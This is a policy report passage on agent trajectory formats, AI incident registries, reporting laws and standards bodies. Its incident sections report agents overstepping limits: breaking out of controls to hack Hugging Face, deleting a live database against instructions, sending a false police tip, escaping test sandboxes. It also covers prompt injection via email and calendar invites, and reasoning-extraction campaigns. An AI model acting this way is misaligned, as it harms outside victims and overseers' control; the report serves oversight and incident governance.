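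A signature proves who signed a record, but not whether its contents are true. Birkholz and colleagues overstated this at first, promising "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" in slides for an IETF meeting in Shenzhen. By the following meeting, the slides in the IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* had corrected the claim.

The proposal is still an early individual draft, which means that no IETF working group has adopted it. Its first version was due to expire on 29 August 2026, and Birkholz and colleagues dated the second version 31 August. In Shenzhen they asked for a small new group of their own or, failing that, a place in the existing group for vCon, a format for recorded conversations between people. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists three other drafts that cite the proposal. Only one depends on it, an extension that would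 carry an agent's record inside a vCon file. Companies could then use vCon's existing rules on consent and redaction to remove a reasoning entry that contains personal data and keep the rest.

### Reasoning text and the copying of models

The signed format has a field for reasoning text that the provider has encrypted, and the readable field can be left empty. When it is, Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, anyone auditing the record depends on the provider's cooperation. Other formats have similar gaps. Letta's software drops "encrypted reasoning blobs" from the sessions it converts because an agent couldn't read them. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, from an open-source monitoring project, warns that reasoning text is usually empty in Claude Code's saved transcripts and always redacted in its telemetry events.

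When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. By 2025, according to their developer documentation, Anthropic and Google were doing something similar. Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, while Google offered summaries of Gemini's reasoning and an encrypted "thought signature". OpenAI also let customers hold encrypted reasoning. Customers of all three companies couldn't read the encrypted block, but they could send it back with the next request so that the model could continue its reasoning.

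Contracts add a second barrier. The 2025 terms of all three companies restricted using their services or outputs to develop competing models. A company could save its agent's runs in ATIF and use them to find faults, but training a rival model on those runs could breach its contract. Harbor promotes ATIF for both finding faults and training models, but its documentation lists no field for recording what the vendor's terms allow.

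Vendors have reason to worry about copying. Training a model on another model's outputs (distillation) can transfer much of its skill at a fraction of the original cost, and reasoning text is especially useful for this. Song and colleagues, for example, check that at least 80% of tool calls come with an explanation in English. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. That month Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, and OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still copying American models. These are the labs' own accounts, and each lab benefits if governments and customers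 see its rivals as copyists.

Sharing records also carries privacy and security risks. Birkholz and colleagues point out that prompts and tool results can contain passwords and personal data, and that reasoning text may include guesses about a user's health or politics. A record can reveal which software version a company runs, which helps an attacker choose a known weakness. It may also preserve a malicious instruction that takes effect again when another AI system reads the file. These risks are good reasons not to publish whole runs, but weaker reasons to hide reasoning from the customer, who supplied much of the sensitive material.

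Customers and investigators lose important evidence when vendors withhold reasoning. In the visa case, a summary might have left out that the model had identified the site as real. Anthropic corrected the account of the cybersecurity break-ins, which a customer with only summaries could not have done. Even the full written reasoning is limited evidence, because it may differ from whatever produced the model's actions, so an investigator would still have to compare it with the tool calls.

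A rival that wants to copy a model needs the reasoning from thousands or millions of runs, while an investigator may need it from only one. Vendors could therefore keep reasoning encrypted by default and decrypt individual runs after an incident, with little risk to their trade secrets. The customer would already hold the encrypted copy, and a signature from the time of the run would make it hard for anyone to swap in another. The IETF draft has fields for all of this but doesn't require vendors to decrypt anything. A vendor that expects decryption to reveal its own mistakes has little reason to volunteer, so this exposure (*x* in the adoption condition) may be a bigger obstacle than copying. Companies that can't accept depending on a vendor for decryption can run an open-weight model on their own machines and record all of its reasoning themselves.

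### Which formats people use

| Proposal | Evidence of use | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ATIF | Several outside organisations read or write it | Real adoption, mostly in testing and research |
| Agent Data Protocol | 13 datasets and three agent programs | Real use in research on training |
| Letta's Trajectory | Letta's own coding agent | A working tool at one company |
| ATOF | NVIDIA's own toolkits | A working format at one company |
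| Signed conversation records | Three other drafts cite it | An early proposal |
| Agent Trace | A specification and sample code | Mostly an announcement |

ATIF has the best evidence of adoption because organisations with no obvious stake in Harbor have written software for it. Besides Transluce and NVIDIA, they include the Go programming language project, whose *Package atif* (2026) reads the format, and the makers of the coding agent vtcode, whose *Module atif* can produce it. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) used ATIF to grade several agents with the same tests. Cursor's command-line agent printed only plain text, so a converter had to infer the structure of its runs from that text.

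That paper describes Claude Code and Codex as producing ATIF natively, which probably overstates their support. Harbor lists both among the agents that generate ATIF within its own framework, and Letta's comparison treats each product's session files as a separate, larger format. The first test in this report's opening section is whether products emit a format by default, and ATIF hasn't yet passed it with the largest vendors. It has spread because outsiders do the conversion, much as data engineers do for OCSF.

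This makes ATIF vulnerable to changes by vendors and to changes in its own specification. A vendor can break a converter by rearranging its session files, or it can empty a field, as Anthropic has largely done with Claude Code's reasoning. ATIF is also changing quickly. In April 2026 Harbor's documentation still listed version 1.4 as current, and vtcode implements that version. NVIDIA's converters produce version 1.7, and its software relaxes some of the rules, according to *nat.atif*. An independent Python package, PyPI's *atif*, has already moved to version 1.8.

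ATOF depends much more on its sponsor. NVIDIA's software can collect events from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, and export them as ATIF or through OpenTelemetry. Customers can therefore use NVIDIA's tools without committing to ATOF. Cursor's repository for Agent Trace had only two commits (saved changes) in January, and in November the specification was still a request for comments, with the same version number and date.

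## AI incident records: databases, official templates and reporting laws

Outsiders seldom see agents' trajectories, so they depend on incident records. People who had no part in the event often write these records from a news story, a court filing or a company's blog post. Several governments now require AI companies to report some incidents themselves. But after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, officials in California, where OpenAI is based, said the state's reporting law didn't cover the incident.

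### Three ways to record an incident

The AI Incident Database is one of the best-known public collections of AI incident records. Its organisers argue that AI systems cause harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies keep repeating the same mistakes. They want the AI industry to study its failures as aviation does.

Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to include it. The database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can open an entry before anyone has proved what happened. Labels for harms and causes come from several separate taxonomies (systems of categories), and none of them covers every incident in the database. A search by cause therefore finds only the incidents that someone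 has labelled.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, designed its reporting framework mainly to help governments collect comparable reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which ten appeared in at least three of the schemes and 19 filled gaps. Only seven are mandatory. The date, the country, the system's name and the company behind it are optional, so a member of the public can report harm from software they can't identify. But unless a government makes more fields mandatory, two reports about the same chatbot may have no details in common that would let an analyst link them.

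In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built an incident catalogue for AI agents because general databases rarely record how an agent came to act. One entry, classed as realised harm, covers a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Another covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers showed could leak data after receiving a specially written email. This flaw counts only as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

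| | AI Incident Database | OECD framework | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | One incident, with all the public reports about it | One incident or hazard | One event, campaign, coordinated advisory or distinct vulnerability |
| Source | Public reports, which editors review | Anyone with knowledge of the incident | Public disclosures from 17 kinds of source |
| Required information | Basic facts; detailed labels are optional | Title, description, AI system's role, person reporting, supporting material, severity, type of harm | Source and quotation, agent's role, autonomy, how the event began, outcome |
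| Unknowns | One taxonomy marks causes as "known" or "potential" | Optional fields can stay blank | Explicit "unknown" values |

Blank fields in incident records cause trouble because they can mean that something didn't happen, that nobody knew whether it did, or that nobody filled them in. Suppose 100 records include ten where a safeguard failed, ten where it worked, and 80 where the field is blank. An analyst who counts the blanks as "no failure" will calculate a failure rate of 10%, but the rate among the known cases is 50%.

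### 602 candidates and 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched sources ranging from vendors' security advisories to court records and found 602 candidates for the registry. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each has a permanent identifier, a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because it could not retrieve a source for them.

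The quotation is evidence only that someone made a claim. A second person reviewed every record but could see the curator's labels, so the team could not measure how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

They warn strongly against reading failure rates from the registry. It doesn't include the number of agents in use or the tasks they completed, and companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked. The share of records with real harm depends mostly on how events became public:

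| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researchers or vendors disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Of the records, 38% involve real harm. If researchers disclosed 200 more flaws that had hurt nobody, the share would fall to 27%, though agents would be no safer. A single source can also shift the figures. Of the 336 records where a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involve real harm, but the share rises to 31% without the records from the largest source and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

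The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about AI assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but this gap is weaker evidence against autonomy than it appears because the two groups have different mixes of sources. Disclosed flaws and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, account for 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 records on autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the share of records involving real harm ranged only from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42%.

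The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. In all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to find. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands on their own, and a developer who relied only on InjecAgent would never test for those.

### Facts about agents that outsiders can't supply

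Even in a registry designed for agents, tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and how the safeguards performed is unknown for 390, because the sources omit these details. The company that ran the agent would have to supply them.

The 23-expert study by Pustozerova and colleagues lists what such a company should document after an attack on its agent. These are some of the main items, with the questions they could answer:

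| Information | Question for an investigator |
|---|---|
| Memory reads and writes | Did an instruction from an earlier session affect this one? |
| Identity and permissions | Whose access did the agent use? |
| Delegation chain | Which person or agent first gave the task, and who passed it on? |
| Tools available and tools used | What could the agent have done, and what did it do? |
| Designed and actual autonomy | Did a person approve the action, as the design required? |
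| Messages between agents | Did one agent mislead another? |

Suppose a company's scheduling agent passes an instruction to its email agent to send a file, and the email agent sends confidential data to a stranger. If the record names only the email agent, the company may restrict the wrong agent. With the delegation chain, an investigator could trace the instruction back to the scheduling agent, and might find in its memory that the instruction came from a malicious calendar invitation a week earlier.

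Pustozerova and colleagues don't want companies to publish all of this. An attacker could cause an incident at a company that must report it, hoping the report will reveal the company's secrets. They suggest that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, with more detail for investigators and courts. That would protect privacy, but readers might lose the information they most need. In Tesla's robotaxi reports, for example, the narratives showed who had hit whom.

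### Who must report, and when

The official regimes differ most in what triggers a report. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the EU and state definitions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the situation as of the end of November.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases |
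| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
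| US federal guidance | "Control incident" or near-miss | Voluntary | Affected parties, government and the public |

The EU has two reporting channels because the company that builds a product often isn't the one that trained the model inside it. Suppose a lender's screening system, built on another company's model, rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The system's provider would report to a national authority, and the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office. Someone then has to recognise that both reports describe the same event. If the same company made the system and the model, it reports to the AI Office instead of the national authority.

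The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report these incidents has formally applied to high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, so there will probably be few reports before then.

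California's definition covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

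Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition and the same 72-hour deadline as New York's, and both take effect at the start of 2027. Three states will therefore have similar rules, which makes compliance easier for companies but repeats any gap in California's definition in the other two.

The information companies must give also varies. The European Commission published a draft template for high-risk systems in September 2025 and another template for general-purpose models later that year. This table compares the Commission's approach, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, with the OECD's fields and the minimum SB 53 requires.

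| Topic | European Commission | OECD framework | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection | First known occurrence (optional) | Date of the incident |
| System | Product identifiers, software and firmware versions | Name, version, autonomy and use (optional) | Whether the incident involved internal use of the model |
| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes in a later report | Categories such as direct cause, misuse or human error | – |
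| Event and harm | Type and severity of harm, mainly to users | Type and severity of harm; groups affected (optional) | Short description and why the incident qualifies |

The Commission lets companies report quickly and explain the cause later, which makes sense when the deadline may be two days. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't formally define the dates. The "end" of an incident could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped, so two companies could record different lengths for identical events.

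### The federal definition of a control incident

The broadest definition comes from voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes as the term the government now prefers.

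In a control incident, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

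Suppose a company tests an agent on a network that should have no internet access, but someone has left a connection open.

| What happens | Classification |
|---|---|
| An engineer finds and closes the connection before the agent uses it | Near-miss |
| The agent uses the connection without permission, but enters no one else's systems | Control incident |
| The agent breaks into another company's server without permission | Control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident |
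| The agent uses the connection because an attacker's hidden text told it to | Not primarily a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction |

Even the agencies don't describe the term consistently. In a press release, the NSA (2026) wrote that control incidents have "real-world impacts", which seems to exclude the second case. A company that relied on the press release might report less than one that followed the full document.

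Notifying the government is one of the guidance's ten practices, but companies don't have to follow them. A federal reporting system is still at an early stage. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. A separate rule on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure was also awaiting White House review that month (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

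### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested these definitions. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI later published a technical report and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate. It also notified the EU's AI Office.

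California officials said the breach didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported either. The clause on deception would apply only if there were evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially increased a catastrophic risk.

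The breach doesn't clearly fit the EU's definition either. Fischer and Presta point out that it caused no death, infrastructure failure or obvious serious damage to property. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. OpenAI may have decided that notifying unnecessarily was safer than failing to notify. The AI Office found the notification insufficient and opened an investigation, so the EU at least had a regulator that could demand more.

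The breach was clearly a control incident under the US guidance, but no federal law required OpenAI to report it. The guidance, which has the broadest definition of an incident, is not binding. The binding state laws define incidents so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, no agent breakout has clearly qualified.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, although it had opposed the law. Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill before signing the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, called that a mistake.

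### When an incident happened, and when anyone knew

Deadlines in these laws generally start when a company discovers an incident, which may be long after it happened. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police is an example of the gap between an incident and its discovery.

Suppose the model sent the tip on 15 July, Anthropic detected it on 25 September, and Anthropic contacted the police on 2 October. Anthropic would have taken 72 days to notice the tip and another seven to contact the police. If the state laws covered such an event, seven days would meet California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. Neither limit would apply to the 72 days when the police had a false tip and Anthropic didn't know the model had sent it.

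A long delay before detection calls for better monitoring, while a long delay between detection and notification calls for faster decisions or a stricter duty to notify. For example, after discovering its breach of a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then used a general public email address. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

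The OECD's only date field records the first known occurrence, so an analyst couldn't calculate either delay from it. The Commission's template adds the date of detection. An authority will know when it received a report, but it would need another field for the date the company told the victim. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, because a company that reports within two days may not yet know when the incident began.

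The federal guidance lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, so it would cover the Philadelphia tip if the model sent the tip without instructions and against its operator's limits. By the same reasoning, the guidance would cover the visa applications from the opening section.

### Why companies stay quiet

Other US laws fill few of the gaps. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). This excludes many incidents that matter to other people. For example, if an agent's break-in cost its developer $5 million, the loss would be only 0.025% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, however badly the victim was hurt. All 50 states have data breach laws, but these apply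 when certain personal information leaks, and most of the reported agent attacks exposed none.

A company that discloses an incident may face legal trouble over it. California opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state's attorney general sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face breach (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state sued even though the breach was too minor to fall under its reporting law, so other companies' lawyers could reasonably conclude that disclosing less is safer.

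Concern about reputation can have the same effect. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and told them only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Companies that disclose more also appear more often in databases, so careless readers may think they are the least safe.

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal fees and lost sales, while staying silent would cost it $25 million if someone else exposed the incident.

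| Chance that someone else exposes it | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 million | Silence |
| 40% | $10 million | Equal |
| 60% | $15 million | Disclosure |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the incident were reportable and exposure also brought the maximum fine, the break-even point would fall only from 40% to about 38%. Raising the chance of exposure would have a much larger effect. GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, so that a victim could tell whose agent had broken in.

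Firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This may help members fix flaws, but it gives outsiders no records to analyse. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, found that details of how the firms use the agreement were unclear.

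### Keeping evidence and protecting candour

GovAI recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. Without the agent's trajectory, an investigator may have to accept the company's account of what caused the incident. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require logs to be kept for at least six months. That may be too short, since an attacker can compromise an agent gradually, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn.

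Storage cost is a weak objection. Anthropic's search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If each were one megabyte, they would take up about 481 terabytes. At a hypothetical monthly price of $20 per terabyte, storing them would cost about $9,620 a month, which is trivial for a leading AI company.

Privacy is a better objection, because those transcripts may contain customers' medical questions or trade secrets, and European law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. A reasonable compromise would be to keep most transcripts briefly, but preserve the full run and the agent's memory as soon as anyone suspects an incident. Runs from internal tests raise fewer privacy concerns, so companies could keep them much longer. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover those runs and near-misses as well.

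A duty to report every near-miss would overwhelm regulators. Johnson reports that researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped their test environments over the summer. Regulators could require individual reports only for the most serious near-misses and yearly totals for the rest, but they would need a common severity scale, and the federal guidance leaves severity scores to future work.

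GovAI also recommends trialling safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal and suggests that companies pay a deposit and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. In the example above, a safe harbour that cut the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $6 million would lower the break-even point from 40% to 24%.

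If reporting an incident cancelled all liability, a developer could run a careless test, report the damage and leave the victim to pay for it. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them sue on evidence from elsewhere. That would preserve more of the victim's rights but reassure companies less. Legal protection may also not be enough to keep companies reporting, since participation in the government's cyber-threat sharing service rose and then collapsed while the legal protection stayed the same. A pilot programme would show whether AI companies respond differently.

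*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine industries with established reporting and finds that few systems serve both learning and accountability. People report mistakes more freely when the recipient can't punish them, but accountability requires the power to punish. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. AI could follow that model, with mandatory reports of serious incidents going to a regulator and confidential reports of near-misses going to a separate body.

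### Common fields and sector fields

Shared fields would matter more if there were several reporting systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a federated system in which government, industry and non-profits run their own collections but use one reporting standard. It is difficult to decide how much of each record should be the same across collections.

A hospital regulator needs to know what happened to the patient, while a financial regulator needs to know how much money customers lost. A single form covering every industry would be long, and most people would leave most of it blank. But if each regulator designs its own form, nobody may notice a fault that affects several industries. Suppose a hospital's booking agent and a bank's payments agent run on the same model, and an update makes both ignore requests for human approval. The hospital reports a failure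 in "CareBook 4" and the bank reports one in "PayAssist". The two incidents will look unrelated unless both reports include the underlying model and its version.

A small set of mandatory fields would solve most of this. It should include a permanent identifier, the dates of occurrence, detection and notification, the product, the model and its version, the outcome, and a link to the preserved evidence. Reports on agents would need further fields for tools, permissions, memory and delegation, and each industry could add its own. OCSF organises security logs in a similar way, with optional profiles and extensions. Every mandatory field should accept "unknown", so that a company with two days to report doesn't have to guess.

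The OECD's seven mandatory fields are a poor core for this purpose because they omit the system's name and the date, though they suit reports from the public. A developer can usually identify its own model and should have to do so, even if a patient reporting the same failure can't.

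## Who writes the standards: the Agentic AI Foundation and Europe's AI standards committee

Someone has to define common fields like these and revise them as agents change. Two organisations could do much of this work. One is the Agentic AI Foundation, which depends on the companies that fund it and use its software. The other is JTC 21, a European committee whose standards can give companies that follow them a legal advantage under the EU's AI Act.

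### A shared connection to tools

The foundation's best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Under MCP, the agent's software acts as a client, and each outside tool or data source has a server. The server gives the client a list of its tools, with a description that the model can read and a schema for each tool's inputs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a request. In the shop's parcel query, a simplified request and reply might look like this:

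```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_order", "arguments": {"order": "5512"}}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "At the depot since Monday"}]}}
```

Without a shared protocol, connecting five AI products to 100 tools could take 500 connectors. With MCP, each product needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 105 pieces of software. The protocol covers the request and the reply, but not why the agent made the request or what anyone should record about it.

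OpenAI announced support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, and Google followed in April. By December, the project counted 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could all act as MCP clients. The download figure has the same weakness as OpenTelemetry's, but support in rivals' main products is strong evidence of adoption.

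Anthropic's rivals had a simple reason to join, since their own agents could use every server that someone had written for Claude. Sharing agents' records offers them much less, as the terms of the adoption condition show:

| Term | Shared tool connection | Shared full records of agents' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from other adopters (*b*) | High, because each new server adds a tool | Low for a model vendor; researchers and investigators gain more |
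| Conversion (*c*) | Negative, because one client replaces many connectors | Some work for each product, though outsiders can write converters |
| Lost lock-in (*l*) | Customers can connect the same tools to a rival's agent | Customers can take their history to a rival |
| Exposure (*x*) | The tool's owner sees a request it needs anyway | Readers may see reasoning text, mistakes and private data |

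MCP makes it easier for customers to switch vendors. A company that has put 40 internal tools behind MCP servers can try another vendor's agent without rebuilding them. But a vendor that refused to support MCP would have had to offer its customers fewer tools or build the connectors itself. A vendor that withholds reasoning text has no such disadvantage, because its agent works just as well for most customers.

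### The move to a foundation

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, which also hosts OpenTelemetry's parent organisation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund. Block contributed goose, an open-source agent, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for giving instructions to coding agents.

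Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the foundation's neutral governance with an early success, OpenAI and Anthropic's January 2026 release of MCP Apps. This extension lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. It drew on OpenAI's app kit and a community project, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. But the two companies had published a joint proposal for it in November 2025, before the foundation existed, and OpenAI had adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it. The rivals therefore started investing in the protocol without a neutral foundation, though having one may have made them more willing to continue.

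### Eight companies with guaranteed seats

The Agentic AI Foundation sells most of its memberships at fixed prices. These are the fees for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Fee | Place on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | None listed |
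| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Free | None, and no vote |

The Platinum tier is full. According to The Stack, its eight members at launch were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seventy start-ups with fewer than 100 employees would together pay as much as one Platinum member, but would not get even one guaranteed seat among them.

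The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page now offers Platinum members "direct input", where one version promised "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The voting rules have given them more than input. The board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. Under the foundation's application rules, a new project needs votes from more than half of all the committee's members, and then the board's approval. Five of the eight companies must therefore vote for a project, and four can block it by voting no or abstaining.

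No company can control the foundation's Technical Committee alone, because each of the eight companies on it has one seat. OpenTelemetry's rules allow one company two of the nine seats on its committee. But the foundation's arrangement gives less protection to its smaller members and outside contributors, who have no representative on the Technical Committee, whereas OpenTelemetry's contributors elect their committee.

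Membership has still grown quickly. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put the total at 247 in August. The newcomers included 21 Associates, among them Stanford University, the physics laboratory CERN and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Center's staff had helped edit the rules for Do Not Track. In the new foundation, the Center can join technical discussions and propose working groups, but it has no vote.

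The working groups are more open than the committee. Nalley wrote in February that members at every level could take part in them. None of the seven chairs listed in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* works for one of the eight founding Platinum companies, and only two of the seven co-chairs do, one at OpenAI and one at Google. The foundation tells members it wants them "holding the pen", but the groups can only make proposals, which go to the board and the Technical Committee.

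### Who can change MCP

Each project controls its own technical direction, so neither the board nor the Technical Committee decides what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a Platinum fee doesn't buy a vote on it. Under MCP's governance rules, proposed changes go through a public process, and a group of Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on them. The group includes two Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers.

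Both Lead Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra already held the role, and Den Delimarsky, formerly of Microsoft, joined him in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The six other Core Maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of AWS. Anthropic's rivals therefore take part in decisions, but they can't overrule the leads.

They can't easily change the rules either. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of all Core Maintainers, or six of the eight, must approve it. A company that belongs to the Linux Foundation must also agree. Even if every Core Maintainer from outside Anthropic wanted to abolish the veto, one of the two Lead Maintainers who hold it would have to propose the change.

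In its defence, the project says that people hold these roles, not companies. According to the original governance proposal, this should prevent capture by any single organisation and keep the work steady when people change jobs. If Delimarsky left Anthropic, he would keep his position and Anthropic would have no right to replace him. This does limit the company's control, but less than OpenTelemetry's cap on committee members from one employer, which MCP lacks.

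The open licence also protects rivals. If Anthropic's employees used their veto to favour Claude, OpenAI or Google could copy the specification and develop it separately. That would be hard now that thousands of servers use the original, so the Lead Maintainers have more power than the licence alone implies. Anthropic also has a reason to be careful, because a split would reduce the number of tools that work with Claude.

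Concentrated authority has a clear advantage in speed. In July 2026 the MCP project released its largest revision so far. The new version no longer relies on long-lived sessions between client and server, so companies can spread requests across many machines. It also sets a formal policy for retiring old features. OpenTelemetry's AI conventions began seven months before MCP and still have no stable release, though they must describe many companies' products, whereas MCP started from one company's design.

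### A working group on traces, but no format

The foundation has a working group on "observability and traceability". Its scope includes tracing what agents do, linking records from different systems, defining standard metrics, and supporting audits and forensics, which is close to what an investigator needs. Pavan Sudheendra of Cisco chairs the group, and Matthew Lee of Datadog is co-chair. Cisco owns Splunk, so both companies sell monitoring products that would be easier to build if agents produced consistent traces.

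The group hasn't given the foundation a trace format comparable to MCP. SAP, a Gold member active in several groups, says these groups plan to produce shared terms, best practices, compatibility guidelines and software system designs, based on existing standards where possible. The group is therefore more likely to recommend OpenTelemetry's conventions than to write a competing set.

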